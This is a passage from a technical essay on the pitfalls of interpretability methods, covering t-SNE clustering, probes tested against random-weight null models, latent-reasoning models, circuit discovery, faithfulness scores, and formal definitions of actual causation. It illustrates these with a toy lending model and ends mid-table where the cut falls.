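The results in favour of t-SNE concern whether clusters in the data appear on the map. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) shows that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. This doesn't mean that clusters on the map are well separated in the data, which is what someone looking at a map wants to know.

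Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply to Chari and Pachter that cell maps are still informative. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP lose distances, but argue that a map should be judged by whether it keeps neighbours and members of the same class together, and that t-SNE and UMAP do this well. However, *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many situations no map with a fixed, small number of dimensions can keep neighbours close and everything else apart.

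Both sides accept that the distances on a map are unreliable, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. The defence is strongest for a biologist who already knows many of the cell types and can check the map against them. An analyst looking for unknown groups in a model's activations has no such labels, but can at least compute the silhouette score of any apparent groups from the original distances. This would have exposed the weaker copy of the cell data.

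### Sentiment in a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this kind of error with BERT, a language model. The researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned about language. They then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and analysed its activations in two ways.

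The researchers first ran PCA on the activations in every layer and tested whether each component correlated with the sentiment of the reviews. Several correlations passed the usual test, which has a 5% chance of a false alarm. At that rate, 100 tests on pure noise should produce about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple comparisons by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so with 100 tests each correlation must pass at 0.05%. The researchers deliberately left the correction out, and they expect the weak correlations not to survive it.

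Second, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. It predicted the sentiment of unseen reviews better than chance. No correction for multiple comparisons removes this result, because the probe really can detect sentiment. The information comes from the words, and the random network only passes it along by turning different words into different numbers. A review containing "dreadful" therefore produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and the probe learns from labelled examples which activations go with which opinion.

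Detecting this requires a *null model*, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. Here it is the same network with random weights. The researchers trained probes on the real BERT and on 100 random versions of it, this time with 1,000 sentences. If k of B random networks do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

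Probes on every layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Accuracy above chance is therefore poor evidence of what a network has learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random networks, and a larger sample might have confirmed a difference.

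For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The researchers also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations that their names produce in another language model, Pythia-160M. This time they randomised the later parts of the network but kept the learned numbers that represent each token at the input. Those numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced the figure to about 38%, while the real layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the real network was clearly better than the random ones, which is evidence that its layers had learned something about geography.

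Shuffling the sentiment labels, a common alternative to randomizing the weights, would not have caught the problem in the random BERT. The words of a review do predict its sentiment, so a probe would succeed on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones. Shuffling tests only whether the activations carry any information about sentiment, not whether training put it there, which is what a comparison with random weights tests. Both tests take little compute, and even 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

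### Interpretable features without training

Heatmaps, like probes, can give plausible results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which heatmaps of images still looked sensible after the researchers randomised the model's weights. This is another reason to test a heatmap by editing the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

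Heap and colleagues (2025) found something similar for sparse autoencoders, which still produced features that looked interpretable when trained on transformers with random weights. Joshi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that automatic labelling can score well on random structure. The usual score measures how well a feature's description predicts which new texts activate it. A feature in a random network might be active mainly on one word. A description that names the word would then correctly earn a high score, even though the feature reflects the word and not anything the network had learned.

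How much this matters depends on what someone wants to explain. The researchers who used a sparse autoencoder to study news headlines wanted to know what makes people click. A feature that picks out headlines about protests is useful for that purpose whether or not the network learned it. But if someone wants to know how a news classifier works, a feature that would appear just as readily in an untrained copy is no evidence of what the classifier learned. Running a tool such as SAEfarer on an untrained copy could show which features these are.

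Experiments that intervene on a model can also produce explanations of random networks, in this case because several incompatible explanations may fit the same results.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Beating a null model shows that training put information into the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe's accuracy is evidence about P(y | h), which is at the first level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, while the claim that the model uses h requires evidence about P(y | do(h)).

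In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed *amnesic probing* as a way to test for use. Instead of asking whether a probe can read a property, they erased the property and observed what happened to the model's predictions. The method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property, such as whether a word is a noun. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights w define a direction.
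2. Remove that direction from every activation a by replacing a with a − (w·a / w·w) w. For example, if a is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), the result is (1, −1), for which the weighted sum is 0.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and compare its predictions with the original ones.

Removing any directions at all may harm a model, so the method also needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. If erasing the property does much more damage than the control, the model probably relied on the property or on something closely tied to it. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on a property.

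In the lender's models, erasing the margin would change only Model 1's decisions. The result is harder to interpret in a large network. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, so the model might still recover the property in a more complicated way. It also removes anything that always accompanies the property. If every positive review in a dataset were about a comedy, erasing sentiment would erase the genre too.

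### Latent reasoning

A recent study applied both kinds of check to *latent reasoning models*, which do part of their reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. Before answering, a model of this kind feeds its internal state back in as the next input several times. Each of these states is called a latent thought. People can't read latent thoughts directly, so researchers have looked for patterns in them.

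One of these models, Coconut, solves puzzles that require following links through a graph. Its developers found that its early latent thoughts spread probability over several possible routes, while later ones concentrated it on the routes that led to the target. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, a procedure that explores all routes of one step, then all routes of two steps, and so on. Other researchers decoded the intermediate results of arithmetic problems from CODI, a model trained to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts.

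In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained both models from GPT-2 and compared them with two controls. The first had the same sequence of training stages as Coconut but used learned filler tokens instead of latent thoughts, so it never fed its state back in. The second was Coconut with the training stages partly mixed up.

The filler-token model showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut, although it had no feedback loop. The version of Coconut trained in a mixed-up order kept the loop but showed the reverse pattern, putting high probability on candidates near the start and less as depth increased. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the order of training than on the feedback that was supposed to explain it. The arithmetic result didn't set CODI apart either, since intermediate results could be decoded more often from the filler-token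 model than from CODI.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent thoughts, or the filler tokens, and measured how many problems each model still solved.

| Model | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed-up training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Filler tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
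| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut does not need its latent thoughts on the graph puzzles, even though it shows the search-like pattern there, with several routes held at once. On arithmetic it does need them, but the pattern is largely absent. Judging the importance of the thoughts by the pattern would therefore give the wrong answer on both tasks.

Removing the thoughts shows whether the model can manage without them, but not necessarily whether it used them when they were present, since it might switch to another method once they are gone. Aswal and colleagues therefore also used activation patching, copying latent thoughts from a run on one problem into a run on another. On the graph puzzles, this restored none of the original output, while copying the activations at the words of the prompt restored much of it. On arithmetic, copying all the latent thoughts together gave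 the strongest recovery in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. The results of the two experiments are consistent, so it is unlikely that Coconut relied on the thoughts in the graph puzzles and switched to a backup method only when they were removed.

The large drop in arithmetic is harder to interpret, because removing the thoughts also gives the model an input format it may not have been trained on. But the filler-token model lost only 5 points when its tokens were removed, so the change of format probably doesn't explain Coconut's loss of 28. The Coconut model with mixed-up training kept returning to early stages that use written reasoning, so it may have improved by going back to writing its steps out. The main experiments used a small model, so they show that such patterns can mislead, but not how often they do in larger systems.

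### A microprocessor with known workings

Even structure that is real and affects the output can give the wrong idea of how a system works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed this by applying popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip. Engineers understand the chip at every level, from its overall logic to its transistors, so the researchers could compare their findings with how it actually works. The methods revealed interesting structure but did not recover how the chip processes information.

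In one experiment, researchers disabled transistors one at a time in a simulated chip running video games. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game but not the others, because those transistors perform simple operations, such as a step in adding two numbers, that only that game happened to need. A neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might wrongly conclude that those parts were specialised for that game.

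This intervention correctly showed that the game would not have started without the transistor, so the mistake would be in how the transistor was labeled. A feature that changes a model's answers about one topic could be mislabeled in the same way, since researchers may have tested it on too few topics to know what it does in general. A chip is an imperfect stand-in for a neural network, because engineers designed it and losing one part often stops it, whereas networks usually tolerate minor damage. The experiment is better evidence for testing methods on systems whose workings are known than for any estimate of how often those methods fail on networks.

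### How researchers word their findings

Joshi and colleagues' pilot study of 50 interpretability papers gives some idea of how common these confusions are. They found that about half of the papers' claims can be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods support. They placed each claim's method and wording on Pearl's three levels, and scored all of the 186 claims except one that rested on conceptual analysis.

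| Wording compared with method | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level or lower | 86 | 46.5% | |
| One level higher | 76 | 41.1% | A patching result described as "the circuit" |
| Two levels higher | 23 | 12.4% | A probing result described as what the model "encodes" |

The gaps were about as common in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain them. They were most common in papers that look for circuits, where on average 64% of claims had one, compared with 35% in applied papers.

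These percentages depend heavily on the coder. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set with some human oversight, and seven language models then coded the same claims from fixed instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% between models. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, it fell from 53.5% in the main set to 41.9%. The models' agreement score on the wording of claims was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the minimum of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Fact-checking against the original papers covered only 12 of the 50, and 16% of the claims checked needed corrections, mostly to where in the paper a claim appeared.

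A more basic weakness is that Joshi and colleagues code the word "encodes" at the highest level, as if it meant that the model would have behaved differently without the encoded information. They acknowledge that many researchers use the word only to mean that a probe can read the information, and their own checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim that needs only associational evidence. Under that reading, many of the two-level gaps would disappear. The study is better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that half of the field's claims are exaggerated.

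### The defence of exploration

Researchers who use clusters, maps or probes can reply that they never claimed to have found a cause, and that an exploratory result only suggests a hypothesis for a later experiment to test. Some critics agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says its statistical framework is not meant for work that generates hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to discourage such work.

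The defence is strongest for the aeroplane photographs, because the researchers tested what the cluster suggested by changing the padding. If the cluster had been an accident, they would have lost only the time spent editing some images. A false lead wastes more time in biology, where testing a supposed new cell type can take months in a laboratory. This may be partly why Chari and Pachter judge maps harshly even as a source of hypotheses.

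The defence works only if the later test uses new data. An analyst who regroups 1,000 heatmaps until one group has a high error rate, and then tests the link on the same 1,000, will often confirm a link that arose by chance. Using new images avoids this problem, and intervening on them also tests whether the model uses the feature.

Testing hypotheses afterwards doesn't help with the ones an analyst didn't think of during exploration. An analyst who searched for fraud on the t-SNE map of financial records would have had no reason to examine the 50 fraudulent users, because they appeared among everyone else.

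## Whether a finding about many cases explains one

Suppose the lender uses Model 1 for online applications and Model 2 for paper ones, and four of the eight applicants applied each way. Changing the postcode then reverses every decision on a paper application and none on an online one, so it reverses half of the decisions overall. That average describes the group but no single applicant, because each decision either depends on the postcode or doesn't. If Ana applied online, her refusal did not depend on her postcode.

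Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as in the imagined drug trial where the treatment saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A trial can't separate those patients, but an analyst can rerun a model on every application and so doesn't have to rely on the average.

Most published circuits are based on averages over many prompts. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect prompts that represent a task, such as addition, and score how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, often using gradients to estimate this. They average each connection's scores over all the prompts, then keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections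 that reproduces a target share of the model's performance, generally at least 80%.

Averaging scores over many prompts suits researchers who want to know how a model does addition in general. It also reduces noise. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that a connection can score highly on a single prompt while contributing little, and that averaging reduces the effect of such misleading scores. They had GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". A circuit of 1,000 connections (out of 32,491) built from average scores recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. Circuits of the same size, each built from a single prompt, recovered less than 50% on that prompt.

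Averaging scores across prompts can combine connections that never work together into one circuit. Suppose connection P scores 8 on addition prompts and 0 on prompts about boxes, Q scores 0 and 8, and R scores 3 on both. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the averages are 4, 4 and 3. A circuit limited to the two highest averages contains P and Q, although no prompt uses both, and leaves out R, which every prompt uses. A connection that scores 40 on one prompt in twenty and 0 on the rest averages only 2, so the circuit leaves it out too, even though it scores far higher than the others on the prompts that use it.

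### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues produced this kind of mixture deliberately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other, entity binding, used prompts that state which object is in which box, for instance a key in box D and a rose in box C, and then leave the model to complete a sentence about what box D contains. They looked for circuits on 600 prompts at a time, kept the top 5% of connections, and measured each circuit's *faithfulness* on new prompts:

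faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and "empty" means the model with all its connections carrying values from a corrupted prompt. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the model and 0 if it matches the empty circuit. Scores can fall outside this range.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
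|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits perform very poorly on each other's task, yet the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Using the mixed circuit to explain why the model answered "60" would therefore include many connections that the addition circuit doesn't have. The high score shows that the mixed circuit contains enough to produce the answers, but not that the model uses all of it for any one answer.

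The effect depends partly on the method. When Rai and colleagues used a cruder gradient estimate, the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes, so that circuit mostly captured one task. The original pattern held in seven of the nine task pairs they tested with that estimate. It also held in GPT-2 when they switched off each connection instead of estimating its effect, though they could do this for only one pair of tasks. They claim only that such mixing can happen and that the faithfulness score doesn't reveal it.

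### Variants of one task

Prompts that look like one task may involve several mechanisms, which is a more realistic concern than researchers mixing addition with boxes by accident. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying details such as the number of people in a sentence, whether they had names or labels like "Person X", and which box in a list the question was about. They then took pairs of variants that differed in one respect and tested each variant's circuit on the other. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

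Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7.

Cases where a circuit transfers in only one direction are hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight boxes in the list, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for last-box questions scored 0.93. On first-box questions, the last-box circuit did at least as well as the first-box circuit. The model may handle the last box with everything it uses for the first plus something more, or it may have two mechanisms that partly overlap.

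Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed both ways as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Some of these failures are slight. The circuit for the last box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit, a gap that barely exceeds the threshold. The threshold also allows for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the search for circuits. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58 (connections in both circuits divided by connections in either). The overlap in the seven pairs was lower, at 0.30 to 0.48, but a good part of the difference between any two circuits evidently comes from the search.

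### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to sort the prompts first and look for a circuit in each group. Their version uses clustering:

1. Score every connection on every prompt, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Reduce each prompt's marks to 20 numbers with PCA and group the prompts with k-means.
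4. Run the usual search for a circuit within each group.

Like Spectral Relevance Analysis, which grouped heatmaps instead of photographs, this clusters explanations instead of inputs. It never uses the names of the tasks.

The method worked well on mixtures of whole tasks. In GPT-2, it divided a mixture of two tasks into seven groups, four containing only sentences about people and three containing only repeated sequences to complete. Each group's circuit was faithful on its own task, but its faithfulness was close to zero on nearly all prompts from the other. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks.

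Results within tasks were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the method put most prompts from the two variants in different groups. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them, compared with two under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of groups in advance, which someone with unlabelled prompts would not know how to do correctly. When the number was not set, the algorithm typically formed ten groups for only two or three variants.

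Rai and colleagues therefore call the clusters hypotheses. The clusters inherit any errors in the gradient scores and depend on choices such as the number of clusters. Each cluster suggests that its prompts share a mechanism, and researchers can check this by testing its circuit on prompts inside and outside the cluster. Even when a cluster is correct, its circuit is an average, though over more similar prompts.

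### Circuits for a single prompt

Wu and Barez work from a single prompt instead of a group. They look for a *query circuit*, a small part of the original model that reproduces its answer to that prompt within a set limit on the number of connections. Unlike an attribution graph, this requires no replacement model. Their main test model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 connections, and their tests included multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.

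For each question, the corrupted prompt keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuit therefore explains the effect of the question, given those options. A general preference for option A would affect the model's answers to both prompts, so the comparison would tend to miss it.

The usual faithfulness score was unreliable for single questions. It divides by the gap between the model's performance on the real and corrupted prompts, which can be very small. On one marketing question, the right option's probability was 0.04 below the average wrong option's with the real prompt and 0.16 below with the corrupted one. A circuit that put the right option 0.10 ahead scored 2.15. In another case, the model did better without the question (0.39) than with it (0.17), and a circuit that did worse than both (0.09) scored 1.32.

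Wu and Barez replace this score with *normalized deviation faithfulness* (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min( |L(model, q) − L(circuit, q)| / |L(model, q) − L(model, q′)|, 1 )

L measures performance, such as the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, q is the real prompt and q′ is the corrupted one. In the earlier example, the logit difference between Austin and Sacramento is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. A circuit with a difference of 1 scores 0.5 by either formula. A circuit with a difference of 7 scores 1.5 by the old formula but 0.5 by the new one, because 7 and 1 are both 3 away from the model's value of 4. The new formula gives a score of 0 to any circuit that misses the model's value by 6 or more.

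The new score stays between 0 and 1, but it still depends on the gap. On the marketing question, where the gap is 0.12, a circuit that misses by 0.12 scores 0. The same miss would score about 0.72 on a question with a gap of 0.43. Scores for different questions are therefore not directly comparable.

Even with the new score, the standard gradient method performed badly. On MMLU astronomy questions, it needed about 100,000 connections, or 25.9% of the total, before its circuits beat randomly chosen ones. Calculating the gradients more finely did not help. Either the answers depend on a large part of the model, or the method is bad at picking the right connections.

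To find out, Wu and Barez had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question. They used the original and the paraphrases to produce ten sets of scores, and hence ten circuits, then ran all ten on the original question and kept the one with the highest NDF. With 5,000 connections, 1.3% of the total, the selected circuits reached an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU. The standard method needed about 200,000 connections to reach the same average, so it had been missing smaller circuits that existed. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger model, 5,000 connections were 0.3% of the total and gave an NDF of about 0.4.

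Wu and Barez describe the 0.6 as meaning that the circuits recover about 60% of the model's performance. The score measures how closely the circuits' logit differences match the model's, averaged over questions, not how often the circuits give the model's answer. A mean of 0.6 could come from circuits that all score 0.6, or from circuits that score 1 for three questions in five and 0 for the rest. To explain one answer, a researcher needs the score for that question, and can compare it with the 0.1 to 0.2 that random circuits get on these benchmarks.

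### Whether a paraphrase's circuit explains the original prompt

A circuit found from one prompt can explain the answer to another, because the source of a candidate circuit doesn't matter much if the test is sound. Wu and Barez test every candidate on the original prompt, including those found from "paraphrases". For the sentences about Mary and John, these were simply other sentences from the dataset, with different names.

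The more serious problem is that the test checks only the logit difference, which a circuit could match while computing it differently from the model. Keeping the best of ten circuits makes such a match more likely. Pure luck can't explain the results, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 on astronomy questions until it had more than 50,000 connections. But adding random noise to the original prompt's scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, as did randomly replacing some of the chosen connections. Paraphrases worked better than either, though part of their benefit may come from disturbing noisy scores rather than from their meaning.

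The circuits for one prompt also differ a good deal. Wu and Barez compared seven circuits for one sentence, each with 500 connections. One circuit came from the prompt itself, five from paraphrases and one from the average over the dataset. Only 66 connections were in all seven. Wu and Barez reasonably take this as preliminary evidence of a common core, but each circuit also has more than 400 connections that at least one other circuit lacks.

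They also found that the model performed poorly with each circuit removed, and they interpret this as evidence that the circuits are necessary. This only weakly supports the chosen circuits, because removing the standard method's circuits, which are much less faithful, had a similar effect.

A better test measured something other than the selection score. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 strongly favoured a stereotypical pronoun, the researchers switched off gender-related sparse autoencoder features that they had located with the best and worst of each prompt's ten circuits. Switching off the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst, and the effect per feature was also larger. High-scoring circuits therefore seem to capture more of what affects the answer. However, even with the best circuits, the average probability gap of 0.54 shrank by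 only 0.06.

A query circuit is good evidence that a small part of the model can come close to the full model's answer on this prompt, but weaker evidence that the model produced its answer that way. A further check would be to change a fact in the question and see whether the circuit's answer changes as the model's does. A circuit that matched one number by coincidence would be unlikely to pass many such checks.

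### How much circuits share across prompts and tasks

How well an average describes one prompt also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring 10% of parts, then defined the task's circuit as the parts that were in that 10% for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks and once with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

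| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, the average describes single prompts well, but it describes prompts from other tasks almost as well. Removing the circuit for addition damages performance on addition about as much as removing the circuit for a science quiz does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Because these blocks are involved in all six tasks, citing them does not explain why the model gave one particular answer rather than another.

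The neuron-level circuits are specific to their tasks but leave out about 96% of the neurons that score highest on a typical prompt. Some of this variation between prompts may be noise in the scores. Yet on most tasks, removing the few neurons that recur lowers accuracy much more than removing random ones. The exceptions are a Boolean logic task, where the difference was small, and the sentences about Mary and John, where accuracy did not change. A preliminary test with sparse autoencoder features in one model gave similar results.

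Li and Subramani also compared two methods for scoring parts. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method can therefore affect a circuit more than the choice of task, so it is risky to infer that mechanisms differ because their parts differ.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

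Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested that inference directly. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The input contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and the model should continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They tested four frequency bands and one mixed condition three times each per model, finding 75 circuits in total.

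The models seem to copy rare and common words in much the same way, even though the circuits differed between bands and those for rare words were larger. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped with words from other bands, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped activations between runs on common and rare words and found them interchangeable. Circuits from the same band differed between repetitions too. When a model has several workable routes, small chance differences can affect which connections the search keeps.

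A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. They first confirmed that six of the models used a different group of components for each rule. Their tests then detected this difference, which makes the result for word frequency much more convincing. They did not test whether the models treat rare words differently at particular positions in the text or through particular features inside a component.

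They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides such distinctions. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each selected component, including ones the search rejected. Doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

These findings don't refute Rai and colleagues, who varied more than word frequency and relied mainly on whether circuits transfer. The addition circuit's score of −0.17 on boxes is hard to explain as an accident of the search. The 86 one-way cases are weaker evidence, since a circuit might fail on another variant only because the search happened to drop a connection that both variants can use.

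### When different circuits mean different reasons

To test whether the model handles questions about the first and last boxes differently, an analyst could begin by repeating the search on fresh prompts about the first box. This would show how much its circuits differ by chance and how well they work on one another's prompts. Connections that most of the searches select would make a more stable circuit. If the stable circuits for the first and last boxes still failed on each other's questions, and clearly by more than repeated circuits for the same box do, the mechanisms would probably differ.

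The analyst would still need to show what the difference is. Suppose the model finds the first box by its position in the list and the last by its letter. If the analyst then takes the activation thought to encode position in one prompt and copies it into another, the object the model names should change for the first box but not for the last. Running the same tests on a model known to use two rules would show whether the tests can detect such a difference.

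Two decisions can also use the same circuit for different reasons. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which an attention head played the same general role for differently worded prompts but carried entirely different signals. In a simpler case, Model 1 subtracts debts from income both for an applicant with an income of 20 and debts of 19 and for one with an income of 1 and no debts. It refuses both because their margin is 1. The first could have got the loan by owing one unit less. The second has no debts to reduce, so only a higher income would have helped.

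## Whether a decision has a single cause to find

Sometimes one decision has several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the lender uses Model 3, which takes income minus debt, adds 3 points for postcode B, and approves anyone who scores at least 4. Everyone in postcode A scores 1 and everyone in B scores 7, so Model 3 makes the same decisions as Models 1 and 2 for all eight applicants.

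Ben is the applicant in postcode B with an income of 6 and a debt of 2. This is what Model 3 decides when an analyst replaces his postcode, his margin (income minus debt) or both with Ana's:

| Postcode | Margin | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 7 | approve |
| A | 4 | 4 | approve |
| B | 1 | 4 | approve |
| A | 1 | 1 | refuse |

If we remove a factor by replacing Ben's value with Ana's, his postcode and his margin are each *sufficient* for the approval without the other, so neither is *necessary*. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. An analyst who changes one factor at a time might wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

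Shapley values do give credit to both factors. With Ana as the baseline, Ben's postcode and margin each get half. But they would also each get half under a rule that required both a B postcode and a margin of at least 2, where Ben would not have got the loan if either had been missing. The scores therefore can't show whether each factor was enough on its own or both were needed.

Whether Ben's margin is necessary also depends on what it is compared with. Someone in postcode B with a margin of 0, meaning a debt as large as their income, scores only 3. Ben's margin is therefore necessary compared with a margin of 0, but not compared with Ana's.

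### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates general claims about what causes what from *actual causality*, which concerns particular events. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a formal definition of actual causality in 2001 and updated it in 2005 to deal with a counterexample. Halpern's 2015 version, whose main condition *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) also sets out, requires three things of a cause:

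1. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. Some other value of the cause would have changed the outcome, if necessary while holding certain other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the cause meets the second condition.

Suppose Ana's values are the only alternatives. Ben's postcode fails the second condition, because with postcode A and his actual margin he still scores 4. His margin fails in the same way. Changing both reverses the decision, so the pair is the cause of his approval, and each factor is only part of a cause.

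The answer changes if the margin can take any value. The second condition requires only that *some* value would have changed the outcome, and a margin of 0 would have. Ben's margin is then a cause by itself, so the pair fails the third condition and his postcode isn't part of a cause. An analyst who uses the definition therefore has to state which alternative values are allowed.

Holding other variables at their actual values helps to identify backups. Consider two programs that approve anyone who has either a B postcode or a margin of at least 2. One checks the postcode first and looks at the margin only if the postcode is A. The other always runs both checks. The programs make the same decision on every application, but the definition gives different causes for Ben's approval:

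- **Postcode first.** The margin check never ran for Ben, so it never passed him. If an analyst changes his postcode to A and holds that fact fixed, the program refuses him. His postcode is the cause.
- **Both checks.** Ben passed the margin check. If an analyst changes his postcode and holds that fact fixed, the program still approves him. The cause is again the pair.

We can't distinguish these cases by editing Ben's application, so we may have to look inside the program to find the actual cause of a decision. Whether that is worth doing depends on the purpose. The order of the checks matters to someone who wants to know how the program reached its decision, but hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the lender treats postcodes fairly.

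Hana Chockler, David Kelly and colleagues have applied this account of causation to image classifiers. They treat regions of a photograph as the variables, cover them in many combinations, and run the classifier on each result. A region's *responsibility* is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must be covered before covering this one changes the label. By the same measure, Ben's postcode has a responsibility of 1/2, because one other factor has to change first. The researchers estimate these scores, then collect the most responsible regions until those regions alone produce the original label. This suits overdetermined decisions, such as when a classifier might recognise a horse from either its head or its hindquarters. But the result can depend on what covers the other regions, because a photograph with large blank areas is unlike most training images.

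### Disagreement over the word "cause"

Actual causation has many competing definitions. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) refers to dozens of papers written to improve on Pearl's account and compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest.

These definitions can give different answers for Ben's approval. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions let an analyst hold other variables at values they did not have. If the analyst first sets Ben's margin to 1, changing his postcode reverses the decision, so his postcode counts as a cause by itself. The NESS test, from legal theory, counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. With Ana's values as the only alternatives, Ben's postcode forms a sufficient set by itself, so it passes this test too.

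All these definitions rely on the same facts about what Model 3 would have decided. Their advocates disagree about which of those facts justify calling something a cause, and no experiment on the model can settle that. For most purposes it is safer to report the facts than to name a cause. Ben's postcode and his margin were each enough for approval, and he would have been refused with Ana's values for both.

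### Later layers that compensate

Neural networks have backups too. Switching off part of a network to see what happens is called *ablation*. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect" in language models, in which later layers compensate for an ablated part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this as one reason ablating an important component can leave a model's behaviour unchanged.

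Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the score of the right answer, a later layer adds nothing, and the rest of the network adds 2. When a researcher ablates the early layer, the later layer adds 2.5 instead.

| Experiment | Early layer | Later layer | Rest | Score |
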